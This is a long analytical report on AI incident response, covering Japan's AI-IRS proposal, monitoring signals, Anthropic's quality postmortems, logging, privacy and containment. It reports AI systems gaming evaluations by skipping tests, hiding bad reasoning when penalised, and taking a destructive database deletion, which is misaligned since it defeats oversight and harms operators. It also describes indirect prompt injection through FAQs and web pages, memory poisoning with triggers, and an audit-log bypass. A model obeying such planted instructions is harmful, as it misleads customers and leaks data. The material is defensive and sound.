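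- If the fetched document contains the false statement, the data is at fault.
- If the document is correct but the answer contradicts it, the model probably made something up.
- If a correct document existed but the search returned an old one, the search needs attention.

Operators can often change only the model's settings. In J-AISI's example, a dataset accidentally contains personal information. Adjusting the model does not remove that information, so an operator who can't block the affected file or table may have to shut down everything. J-AISI proposes letting operators block a single data source, search condition or outside service, or switch to a backup database.

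The summary edition also suggests running the service without retrieval for a while. This needs care, because a model without access to the company's returns policy may invent one. For questions where a wrong answer costs money, sending customers to human staff is probably safer.

Indirect prompt injection makes the investigation harder because the harmful text may be in material that other people can change, such as a web page. The page's owner or the attacker may have changed it before an investigator opens it. A log that holds only the page's address would then be of little use, so the team needs a copy of the text that the model received.

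J-AISI proposes recording an agent's plans, reasoning, tool calls and the notes it saves to memory, so that a responder can find where the agent first departed from its task. A model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached a decision. Tool calls are better evidence of what the agent did.

J-AISI's guidance would let responders contain an agent by stopping its outside calls, individual modules or memory updates separately. The factory in its shipping example could block shipping orders and let the agent continue planning production. Memory needs its own control because an agent may save a malicious instruction from a report and act on it days later. Nimura adds that people should be able to take over the work of any part that responders stop. J-AISI also wants the controls to run through a separate interface with higher privileges, so that a malfunctioning agent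 could not interfere with them.

These measures help only if they take effect in time. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a person reading the logs could have explained it but not prevented it. The summary edition calls for real-time checks of messages between components. For actions that nobody can undo, the system would have to wait for the result of the check before acting.

Stopping only the smallest possible part, as J-AISI prefers, also has a risk that the book does not discuss. If an agent replacing a supplier has cancelled the old order but not yet placed the new one, blocking its purchasing tool leaves the factory with no order. A responder therefore needs to know which actions must be completed together, as well as which component is misbehaving.

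### The proposed architecture

The book then turns to a future system that would do much of this work automatically. It has three main parts:

- **Metadata on configuration and provenance** is a record of what the AI system consists of and where each part came from. It covers models, training data, retrieved data, software libraries, outside services, agents and user memory, and shows which parts depend on which.
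- **The extended runtime** is a layer of software around the running AI system. It records what the system does and holds a registry of containment measures that it can carry out, such as disconnecting a service or switching to another model.
- **AI as an Incident Judge** is a separate AI that infers the cause of an incident and chooses the smallest containment measure that should be enough.

During development, the model's developer and the service provider supply the metadata and register the containment measures. Once the system is in use, AI-IRS compares its logs and alerts with the metadata and with outside information, such as the CVE list of publicly known software vulnerabilities. If something looks wrong, the Judge traces it through the dependencies, selects a measure and sends the decision to the extended runtime, which carries it out. AI-IRS then records how well the measure worked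 so it can respond faster to similar incidents.

J-AISI contrasts the Judge with automation that follows fixed rules. A fixed rule might switch off the shop's chatbot whenever more than 5% of its answers mention refunds. The Judge would be expected to determine that all the strange answers used the same document, which somebody had added on Monday, and that blocking it would leave the rest of the service intact.

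The registry is the most practical part of the design because, to fill it in, somebody has to work out before an incident which parts can be stopped separately and what else would stop with them. The registry also limits the harm a mistaken Judge could do, because the Judge can only choose measures that already exist. However, J-AISI wants to add measures as experience grows and does not specify who would approve them.

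J-AISI specifies the Judge in much less detail, with no required accuracy and no rule for when it must refer a decision to a person. J-AISI promises that people will keep the ability to control and explain what AI does, but the book also describes a closed loop that runs from detection to recovery on its own. Those aims are compatible only if someone can inspect and overrule the Judge's decisions, and the book doesn't explain how that would work.

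An attacker could also target the Judge. The Judge has to read the text containing a prompt injection to investigate it, and that text might instruct it to treat the document as safe. J-AISI asks for separate privileged access, controlled sharing of the metadata and logs good enough for an audit. These precautions would limit the damage and help investigators afterwards, but they would not stop the Judge from being fooled. The book contains no experiments, which would be needed to show whether an AI can diagnose such failures reliably.

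Another problem is that the Judge in J-AISI's design infers the cause before picking a containment measure, whereas Microsoft's rule is that containment must not wait for the investigation. The design could accommodate both approaches if the registry included broad measures for immediate use, such as passing every conversation to human staff, and the Judge narrowed them after finding the cause. J-AISI's emphasis on avoiding unnecessary shutdowns makes this option easy to overlook.

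### The poisoned FAQ with and without AI-IRS

J-AISI illustrates the benefits with three invented scenarios, each told once for an "unmanaged" organisation and once for an "ideal" one. In the clearest, Company G provides a language model, Company H adapts it for call centres, and Company I uses it to answer customers from a database of frequently asked questions (FAQ). An attacker secretly adds an instruction to part of the FAQ that makes the system tell customers all returns are free whenever it fetches that part.

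In the unmanaged version, the promises begin at two in the afternoon and quickly spread on social media. Return requests overwhelm the warehouse. Investigators find no trace of the planted instruction. Company G correctly reports that its model is working normally, and Company H correctly reports nothing unusual in its records of how it adapted the model, but neither finding explains the incident. Company I suspends its use of AI without learning what happened.

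In the ideal version, monitoring immediately detects the suspicious change to the FAQ. The system switches to a backup FAQ, and customers never receive a wrong answer. An AI then writes a report identifying an indirect prompt injection, and Companies G and H use the details to strengthen the model's safety training and filters.

| | Without AI-IRS | With AI-IRS |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | False promises to customers | A suspicious edit to the FAQ |
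| What the logs contain | Records of how Company H adapted the model, but no trace of the instruction | FAQ edits, the documents behind each answer, and the prompts |
| What goes off | The whole AI service | The altered FAQ |
| What stays on | Human staff and a warehouse full of returns | The model, the search and customer service, using the backup FAQ |
| What the companies learn | Nothing about the cause | Which text caused the problem and how it got in |

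The ideal version depends on catching the edit before a customer asks about returns. A monitor looking for unnatural edits could plausibly catch a command addressed to a machine, which looks odd in an FAQ. It would probably have missed the shop's old Christmas promotion, a genuine company document that an authorised employee had added.

The record of which documents were used for each answer would have helped in both cases. Even if the monitor misses the edit, an engineer who receives one complaint can trace the false answer to its document and then find every other customer whose conversation used it. This requires no AI judge, so a company could build it now.

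Switching to the backup may not remove the fault. If the attacker changed the FAQ three weeks ago and Company I makes a new backup every night, all the recent backups may contain the attacker's instruction. To avoid restoring it, the company would need older copies and a record of when each entry changed.

Records like these could also affect who pays. J-AISI discusses the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, a United Nations template for national laws on contracts made by automated systems. Under Article 7, an automated action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Article 8 makes an exception if that party could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew or should have known that it was unexpected. J-AISI argues that nobody can judge what was reasonable to expect without records of why the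 system acted. The argument is convincing, although a company's own records may show that it should have expected the action.

### Information from suppliers

Company I controlled its own FAQ, so it could have solved much of the problem alone. In another of J-AISI's scenarios, the fault lies further up the supply chain. Company E retrains Company D's model for Company F, using data from several sources, some of it mislabelled. Company F's AI later makes bad business decisions and damages the firm's relationship with a partner. Nobody can find the cause because Company E did not keep adequate training logs. In the ideal version, Company E's records identify the mislabelled data, and the system repairs the model before a human intervenes.

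J-AISI proposes three ways for companies to share what responders need: a bill of materials, a common response protocol and an early-warning network.

A **software bill of materials** (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, so a company can check whether it uses one later found to be faulty. An SBOM for AI also lists models and datasets. The Approach Book uses the concept described in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, published with its G7 partners.

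The concept has become more specific since then. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements in seven groups: the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office was among the publishers. The elements are voluntary, but many of them would be useful in an incident:

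- The model's version and the time of its last update help a responder see whether the fault began with a change.
- A cryptographic hash, which acts as a fingerprint of the model file, can reveal whether someone has replaced or altered the file.
- The model's lineage shows which earlier model it came from, so that a company can tell whether a fault in that model might affect its own.
- A description of data flows shows which outside services the system contacts, and therefore what might need disconnecting.

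An SBOM would have helped less with the poisoned FAQ, because it could list the FAQ database as a component but would not normally show that somebody had changed one entry that morning. Checking the CVE list would not help either, because one company's altered FAQ is not a published software vulnerability. J-AISI recognises that an SBOM does not cover how an AI system behaves in operation, so its own metadata is broader and the summary edition describes a repository that changes with the system.

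J-AISI also refers to the Cyber AI Profile, a NIST project that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile calls for analysing model logs and suspending the autonomy of compromised AI systems. J-AISI presents AI-IRS as a way to put such requirements into practice.

A **common response protocol** would set out in advance what companies should stop during an incident and how they should recover. If Company E withdrew its retrained model, for example, Company F would need to know whether the previous version still worked with its current tools and documents. J-AISI has not drafted the protocol, but wants it to use a shared data format so that companies can understand each other's records during an emergency.

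An **early-warning network** would let organisations share vulnerabilities, warning signs and countermeasures. A single company sees only a small part of the effects of a flaw in a popular model. J-AISI would limit who sees what and keep the shared information to a minimum. It also wants procedures for correcting false alarms, which matter because a mistaken warning about a popular model could lead hundreds of companies to switch it off. J-AISI does not say who would run the network or pay for it.

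### Weaknesses and missing guides

J-AISI presents no tests of AI-IRS. Its three scenarios are hypothetical, and in the ideal version of each, the system finds the right cause and containment works. None shows the Judge attributing the failure to the wrong component, or a case where shutting everything down was correct. The scenarios illustrate what J-AISI hopes AI-IRS will achieve, but not how often it would succeed.

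The scenarios also judge success partly by whether the company later uses more AI. After AI-IRS blocks one unauthorised shipment, the factory's managers expand its autonomous operations and leave the site unstaffed at night. One successful containment is a weak basis for that decision. The managers would need to know how many bad orders the system had missed and how often it had blocked good ones.

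The book's use of "detective controls" could mislead readers, because J-AISI includes containment and recovery under that term. Its Japanese announcement uses the equivalent term, so this is not a translation error. Auditors usually call controls detective if they reveal a problem, as alarms and log reviews do, and corrective if they limit or repair damage. Nelson and colleagues also separate detection from containment, which they put under Respond and Recover instead of Detect. A manager who asked only whether the company had good detective controls might hear about its monitoring system and never learn that nobody could switch the agent off. J-AISI's distinction between observability and controllability avoids this confusion, so readers would do better to use it.

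J-AISI's attribution of the four phases to revision 3 of SP 800-61 matters less, because Nelson and colleagues include a table that maps the old phases to the new functions. But the mistake leads J-AISI to overstate what AI-IRS adds. The book presents continuous improvement as an extension of the existing framework, although revision 3 already calls for it. J-AISI does add the idea that an AI would do much of the improving.

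A more serious problem is that J-AISI describes AI as updating itself and evolving during operation. In many deployed systems, the model's weights stay fixed until someone installs a new version. The material around the model changes from day to day, including the conversation, the agent's memory, the documents and the tools. Nimura's slides describe this better, attributing changes in behaviour to contact with real users, data, tools and outside systems.

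Responders who believe the model has changed itself may start by retraining it, which is slow and can introduce new faults. If the weights are fixed, they can keep the same model and compare the documents, memory and tools from before and after the trouble began. They can also rerun a recorded request with one document removed, though they need to repeat the test because the answers vary. This makes AI incidents easier to investigate than the book suggests and strengthens J-AISI's case for keeping detailed records.

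The book also focuses on systems and neglects people. Nimura proposes evaluating readiness by recreating real incidents, but acknowledges that organisational readiness is "not specifically described" in the book. A company therefore can't learn from it who should be on call, who may stop a profitable service, or who should tell customers. J-AISI's definition of a posture requires an organisation to make such judgments and explain them, so a company could build the whole architecture and still not meet that definition.

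Small firms could not build that architecture themselves, and most would depend on their suppliers for it. But they could use the book to set a few simple requirements when they buy an AI service. For example, a shop could ask for a record of the documents behind each answer, a way to remove a document without calling the supplier, and a switch that sends customers to human staff.

J-AISI said in January that it expected to turn experience from design and operation into implementation guides and procedures, and the summary edition has a space for further types of AI system "to be added later". In its July overview, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) still listed only the Approach Book under incident response. Its list of publications up to 23 July 2026, *アウトプット*, includes new guides on data quality, chief AI officers, healthcare and robotics, but none on AI-IRS. That list is weak evidence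 on its own, because it also leaves out the Approach Book.

The March 2026 annual report doesn't announce an AI-IRS guide either. It includes plans to collect and analyse AI incidents in areas such as power grids and transport, and cites a government plan to roughly double J-AISI's staff.

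## How do organisations notice that an AI system is failing?

J-AISI's best case begins with a monitor that detects a bad document before any customer sees its effects. Anthropic, however, has described in detail two periods, one in 2025 and one in 2026, when its Claude models gave worse answers and users noticed before the company's own tests detected the problem.

Observability, as J-AISI uses the term, requires both a signal that something is wrong and records that let someone check. An organisation can have the records and still notice nothing. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives an example from ordinary cloud computing. In 2019 a thief copied data on more than 106 million people from the bank Capital One. The bank's logs had recorded the intrusion, but no alarm went off, and the bank learned of the theft from an outsider.

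### What each signal can and cannot reveal

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User complaints | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Harm that users can't see, such as a data leak |
| Output classifiers, which label answers as harmful or harmless | Known kinds of harmful answer, within seconds | New kinds of harm, and polite answers that are false |
| Quality scores on a set of test questions | A broad decline after an update | Rare faults, and attacks that wait for a particular phrase |
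| Tool calls and use of credentials | An agent departing from its routine | Damage done with a familiar tool in a familiar way |
| Changes to the documents a system retrieves | Tampering, before it affects an answer | A genuine document that is out of date |
| Outside researchers | Weaknesses the company overlooked, including in its monitoring | Whatever they can't reach or choose not to report |

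Ordinary software monitoring detects few AI failures because it checks whether a service is running, how fast it responds and how many errors it produces. Microsoft describes an email agent that asks a research agent to look something up. The research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes the text on, and the email agent forwards confidential documents to strangers. Every health indicator stays normal because nothing has crashed. The warning sign is that the email agent is acting on text from an untrusted web page, so Microsoft recommends recording where each piece of input came from and how far the system should trust it.

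Average quality scores can also stay high during an attack. CoSAI summarises research on AgentPoison, a technique that plants records in an agent's memory or document store. The agent retrieves these records only when a request contains a certain trigger. In tests on three agents, the planted records were retrieved at least 82% of the time when the trigger was present, while accuracy on ordinary requests fell by at most 1%. A team watching overall accuracy would probably dismiss a fall that small. CoSAI recommends inspecting new memory entries as the agent saves them, which would give the team a better chance of finding the attack.

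Microsoft advises organisations to learn an agent's normal pattern of tool calls, document searches and text volume, then raise an alert when the agent departs from it. This catches sudden changes, but it can miss tool misuse that began on the agent's first day, because the baseline will include that misuse.

Unusual activity is also weak evidence on its own. According to the trade publication TechInformed, Microsoft's investigators treat more than 50 uses of its Copilot assistant by one person in an hour as worth checking, but warn that enthusiasts and automated tasks can produce the same pattern. Two related events are stronger evidence. If a password or access key appears in a model's answer and someone lists the account's keys within the next hour, a thief may already be using it. The company should replace the exposed credentials even if nobody lists the keys.

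An agent's written reasoning can give an earlier warning. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that intent often appears there before the agent acts. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite a case from OpenAI in which an agent's reasoning showed its plan to cheat on a coding evaluation by skipping the tests. The same research found that penalising a model for such reasoning can lead it to hide the bad behaviour, so developers who want to keep this signal have to be careful about training against it.

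Outsiders sometimes find faults in the monitoring itself. In 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman told Microsoft that people could get Copilot to summarise a file without leaving an entry in the audit log. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August 2025 but reportedly chose not to notify customers. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) mentions no specific harm. But a customer who searched the logs from before the fix could have wrongly concluded that nobody had read a file, and would have had no reason to suspect that entries were missing.

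### Three bugs at Anthropic

The best public account of slow detection is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025. It describes how three faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude overlapped for several weeks.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | About 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model start going to servers configured for much longer inputs |
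| 25 August | A faulty setting starts putting stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code, into some answers |
| 26 August | New code for choosing words exposes a hidden fault in the software that prepares Claude for Google's chips |
| 29 August | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads traffic sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
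| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the setting behind the stray characters |
| 4 September | Anthropic corrects the routing and reverses the word-choice code for one model, Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | After further user reports, it reverses that code for another model, Opus 3 |
| 16 September | The routing fix finishes reaching Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud, with Amazon's Bedrock service still to come |

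Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. That hesitation is understandable. The programmer Simon Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

The notice Willison quotes covered only one part of the problem, a 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1 that also affected Opus 4. Other models were still giving bad answers after that period ended, and on 12 September Anthropic was still adding a model to its list of affected models in *Model output quality* (2025). The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and an organisation that finds one real fault can be tempted to attribute every complaint to it.

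The word-choice fault was especially hard to diagnose. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating how likely each candidate is. To save time, the chips used an approximate method to find the likeliest candidates, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this problem until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

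Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. To illustrate the noise with invented figures, suppose a model normally gets 70% on a fresh sample of 1,000 questions. Chance alone typically moves that score by about 1.4 points. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers and every one of them failed, the score would fall by less than 0.6 points. The team would need roughly 27,000 questions for a fall of that size to be twice the typical chance variation.

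The effect could have been much larger in the worst hour, but only a test running on the live service at that time would have measured it. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems and to develop more sensitive tests.

The share of requests also understated how many people the faults affected. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", meaning a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got many bad answers in a row while others got none. Counting affected users as well as requests would probably have made the problem look more urgent.

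Within six months, users were complaining again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. One change introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from a session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of testing, but only a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

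Meanwhile, outsiders were taking their own measurements. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Anthropic's postmortem did not confirm everything in the audit, but an audit of that size is much easier to investigate than a general complaint that Claude has got worse.

The 2025 promises may have helped, since the 2026 faults were in a different layer and Anthropic doesn't list the faults its new tests caught. But the second episode suggests that better evaluations will not replace complaints any time soon. A company should make complaining easy, attach technical details to each complaint automatically, and compare the number of complaints with the dates of its recent changes. Anthropic admits that it didn't immediately connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with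 that day's traffic change.

### Why most alerts can be false

Automated classifiers are faster than complaints, but they have trouble with rare events. Suppose an assistant holds 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 100. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Both figures sound excellent, yet the share of its alerts that are real is

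95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

There are so many harmless conversations that even a tiny error rate produces about 10,000 false alerts a day. At three minutes per alert, the company needs about 63 reviewers working eight-hour days, and more than 99% of what they read will be harmless.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. For example, a second check that runs only on flagged conversations might keep 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

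| | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 63 |
| With an independent second check | 86 | 100 | 46% | Just over 1 |
| With a second check that repeats many of the same mistakes | 86 | 2,000 | 4% | 13 |

The last row shows the case where the second check keeps 20% of the false alerts. This could happen if both checks react to violent words, so both flag a crime novelist. The second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence, such as the tools the agent called or the account's history, than if it is another language model reading the same text.

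The second check raises the number of harmful conversations the company misses from 5 to about 15 a day. That trade is easy to accept for spam but may not be for help with a weapon, where the company might prefer to pay for more reviewers.

Fewer false alerts also make an outbreak easier to detect. If harmful conversations doubled overnight, the classifier alone would produce about 95 more alerts a day. Its daily total would vary by about 100 through chance even with steady traffic, so nobody could be confident that harmful conversations had increased. With the independent second check, the total would rise from about 186 to 271, far more than the usual chance variation of about 14.

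These calculations may overstate how well the classifier works, because its 95% would normally come from a test on known kinds of harm. It may catch far fewer cases of a new attack. A team should therefore also have people read a small random sample of conversations that no classifier flagged.

### Deciding what is urgent

Triage means deciding which signals need attention first. Under CoSAI's procedure, a team first verifies that an incident is real, then estimates its scope and assigns it a priority. That order suits most alerts, but an agent could finish copying a customer database while the team is still verifying the alert. Teams should wait for less verification when the potential harm is greater.

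| Question | A chatbot promises free returns | An agent starts listing access keys it has never used |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | Customers who ask about returns | Anyone whose data the keys unlock |
| How badly? | The cost of posting a parcel | Possibly a large data breach |
| How fast does it spread? | One conversation at a time | Across many systems within minutes |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Yes, the shop can pay for the returns | No, nobody can recall stolen data |
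| When should it go to someone senior? | The same day | At once, before anyone knows the cause |

It is easy to misjudge how fast a failure is growing because the first figure responders get is usually a total. The shop's four hundred conversations mattered less than how many more there would be by the next morning. Severity rankings also go out of date. An unrelated change raised the share of requests affected by Anthropic's routing fault from 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour, so someone should reassess even minor open incidents after each update.

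Microsoft argues that escalating unnecessarily does little harm, whereas escalating late can do a lot, so staff should never fear blame for a false alarm. This is right about a single alarm. Suppose waking an engineer costs €200 and an hour's delay in responding to a misbehaving agent would cost €20,000. Waking the engineer is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. An alert from the two-stage check above would easily exceed that threshold, while one from the classifier alone would fall just below it.

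But the two-stage check still produces 100 false alerts a day, and a manager who received them all would soon stop reading them. A team therefore needs written rules for what must go upward. Reasonable triggers would be:

- any credible sign of death, injury or leaked personal data, even if the evidence is weak
- an action that nobody can reverse, or an agent using access it has not used before
- a number of affected people that is growing faster than the team can review cases
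- a fault that the person handling it has no authority or technical means to stop

Below these thresholds, staff can investigate first. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* also recommends weighting severity by the setting and the people affected, as well as the number of records involved. A reviewer who sees only the flagged text can't assess these, so an alert should also include which product the text came from and what the system was able to do.

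### Records that must exist beforehand

Once an alert looks real, responders have to find out what happened using only the records the system was already keeping, so each missing record rules out a particular line of inquiry. Lambros of Zenity wrote in his abstract for NIST's May workshop that forensics "collapse" unless an organisation has captured, before the incident, what it would need to reproduce a failure.

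| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The user's prompt | Nobody can tell whether the user asked for the harmful answer |
| The output | Nobody can establish what the system said, since asking again may give a different answer |
| The model's version and settings | Responders can't tell whether an update caused the fault, or repeat the request under the same conditions |
| The system prompt, meaning the provider's standing instructions to the model | A bad instruction looks like a fault in the model |
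| The retrieved documents, as the model received them | A false statement in a document looks like something the model invented |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | Responders can't list the orders, messages or files they need to put right |
| Changes to memory | An instruction saved weeks ago seems to come from nowhere |

The system prompt is easy to neglect because it rarely changes. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed the behaviour to a change in the system prompt, so Ezell and colleagues use it as an example of a system prompt causing an incident. A team with a dated copy of every version of the prompt could have compared the last two within minutes, while a team without those copies might have started by examining the model.

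The records also need a common identifier, so that responders can connect a question with the searches and tool calls it led to. Microsoft recommends keeping the same identifier for a whole conversation, because some attacks build up over many messages that each look harmless. If an agent's memory lasts for months, the identifiers need to link events over months too.

CoSAI gives the longest public list of what to record. It covers ten kinds of telemetry, from prompt injection alerts to system updates and shutdowns, and twelve details to log. These include the time, the user or machine responsible, the prompt and output, the model version, retrieved documents, tool calls and a session identifier. Some of the twelve are weaker evidence than others. Logging the model's confidence, for example, might not have helped with the shop's chatbot, which could have been very confident about free returns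 because it was accurately repeating a document.

CoSAI's list of twelve items leaves out the system prompt and changes to memory. Elsewhere, CoSAI asks for versions of the system prompt, and one of its sample playbooks includes monitoring memory updates, but an engineer who copied only the list would miss both.

Besides telemetry, the CoSAI framework covers roles, exercises and communication. It also matches threats and defences to five designs: a plain model, a model with memory, a RAG system, an agent, and an agent that uses RAG. This is its most useful feature, because a team can look up its own design and ignore most of the rest. The document is less reliable as a set of instructions. It sorts incidents into four groups in its summary and five different groups later, which would confuse anyone using it for triage. It recommends the CACAO standard format for playbooks that software can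 run, but five of its six sample playbooks rely on a "decision" step that isn't among the CACAO step types it lists. A team would probably have to rewrite those five before automating them.

Commercial logs leave out some of the items on these lists. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot records the user, the time, the files consulted and their sensitivity, and the versions of the agent and model. It also flags suspected prompt injections. It does not store the full text of prompts and answers, so investigators have to get that from separate tools.

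In June, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook that works within this limit. Investigators first establish who used the system and when, then what it accessed, and finally judge the alerts against that background. This order makes sense because, as TechInformed reports, Microsoft treats a flag for a jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's safety rules) as a possible sign of an attack, not confirmation. The method works less well for agents that people can use without logging in, because the log may not identify the user.

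Outsiders have even less information. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that let a malicious email extract private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether the model had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the user's, or had recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. Those explanations call for different repairs. To decide between them, an investigator would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and a history of changes to its defences.

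### Privacy against forensic records

A company could avoid most of these gaps by logging everything, but people tell AI systems about their illnesses, their legal problems and their employers' secrets. Thieves would want to steal a complete log, and curious staff might be tempted to read it. In the base-rate example, 99,999 of every 100,000 conversations are harmless, so almost none of the private text in the log would help anyone investigate a harmful one.

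Protecting that text can make failures harder to diagnose, as Anthropic's 2025 investigation shows. Its internal controls limited how and when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't examine the failed answers they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The company doesn't say how many days this added. It responded by promising tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy, rather than by weakening the controls, and asked people to keep sending feedback.

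How long records are kept matters as much as who can access them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic corrected its routing fault 30 days after the fault began, so under the default limit the earliest evidence would be expiring as the engineers finished. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Those customers should keep their own logs, because the provider may have none.

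Microsoft says that both sides have to compromise and that companies should settle the terms before an incident. The most promising approach is to keep information about conversations for longer than their text. Suppose the shop kept the text for 30 days but kept, for a year, a list of the documents used in each answer. If it discovered an old promotion in the folder, it could find every conversation that had used it without reading anyone's messages. It would then need the text of only those conversations to learn exactly what the chatbot had promised.

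Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a limited period and extending that period if an investigation begins. They would also keep logs for longer where an agent does something risky, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. This seems right, as long as someone can stop the automatic deletion as soon as they suspect an incident. If they need a week of legal approvals first, some of the evidence may be deleted while they wait.

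A list of documents is not enough for every incident, because investigators of an indirect prompt injection need the documents' text. An agent that can spend money or delete data therefore needs fuller records than a chatbot that answers parcel queries, with tighter limits on who may read them.

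## How do they stop the harm before the cause is known?

Even with good records, finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. Brennen therefore recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it. The plan sets out what responders should do with the system when they know it is causing harm but don't yet know why.

Such a plan can be short. In one for the shop's chatbot, the duty engineer could send any topic to human staff without asking anyone. She would save the current documents and instructions before changing them, and a manager would review her decision the next morning.

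### Measures from narrow to wide

| Measure | What it stops | What it breaks | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an input pattern or an account | A known attack phrase or one abusive user | Innocent requests that match the pattern | A filter that staff can edit at once, and accounts that are hard to replace |
| Quarantine a document | Answers that rely on it | Correct answers that also need it | A record of the documents behind each answer, and a way to hide one |
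| Revoke a tool or credential | One kind of action, such as refunds | Every other job that uses it | Separate credentials for each agent, and a list of what depends on them |
| Require human approval | Bad actions that a reviewer recognises | Speed | A queue for pending actions, and enough reviewers |
| Limit the rate of use | Part of the harm in each hour | Service for heavy but honest users | Limits for each user and action, with exceptions for critical customers |
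| Switch models | Faults in the model itself | Instructions and tools designed for the old model | A second model that the team has tested with the same tools |
| Fall back to people | Almost everything the AI does in that service | Speed and opening hours | Trained staff who can see the customer's records |
| Shut down | All new actions by the system | Every service that depends on it | A switch that the agent cannot reach, and a fallback for users |

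Blocking a phrase takes minutes, but an attacker can get round the block by rewording the request. Quarantining a document is more reliable if the team knows which document is causing the problem. The shop's engineer removed the old Christmas promotion from the folder. Moving it somewhere the chatbot couldn't search would have worked just as well and preserved the evidence.

Revoking a credential can stop an agent from using a tool regardless of its instructions, yet organisations often delay. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked credentials, found that 64% of the valid credentials it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). A plausible reason, given in the headline, is that engineers are afraid to revoke a credential when they don't know what it is for.

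AI systems make this worse by creating service accounts, access keys and links between agents that never appear in the response team's inventory, according to Saul's *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2026), the slides for his talk at NIST's May workshop. He recommends listing each credential with the business function it supports, a human owner and a tested procedure for revoking it.

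Human approval works only if there are enough reviewers. If an agent issues 300 refunds an hour and each takes two minutes to check, the company needs ten reviewers. Requiring approval only above $200 might reduce that to one, but a fault could then issue thousands of small refunds without review. A cap on the total refunded each hour would limit the loss. Rate limits don't help against a single destructive action, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database.

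Switching models makes most sense when the trouble began with a model update. If the trouble came from a bad document, a new model that reads the same document will probably repeat the mistake.

CoSAI matches containment measures to the design of the system:

- For a plain model, it recommends stricter checks on inputs, filters on outputs and a lower "temperature", the setting that controls how random the answers are.
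- For a model with memory, it recommends resetting the memory, isolating sessions and clearing the conversation history.
- For a RAG system, it recommends quarantining the data source and checking what the search returns.
- For an agent, it recommends disabling tools and tightening authorisation.

Some of these measures carry risks. Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent but not more accurate, so it might have made the shop's chatbot promise free returns more often. Resetting an agent's memory can erase the planted instruction that investigators are looking for.

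CoSAI tells teams to make forensic copies before containment. That is sensible for a chatbot but too slow for an agent that is deleting records. The team can revoke such an agent's credentials first and copy its memory afterwards, because revoking credentials leaves the memory intact.

CoSAI's playbook template includes a checklist of immediate containment steps but no entry for the disruption each step would cause. Saul warns that customers often improvise containment during an incident and do more damage than the attacker. For example, rolling back a model can break services that depend on it, and isolating a RAG system's document store can take the whole product down.

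### What a wrong diagnosis costs

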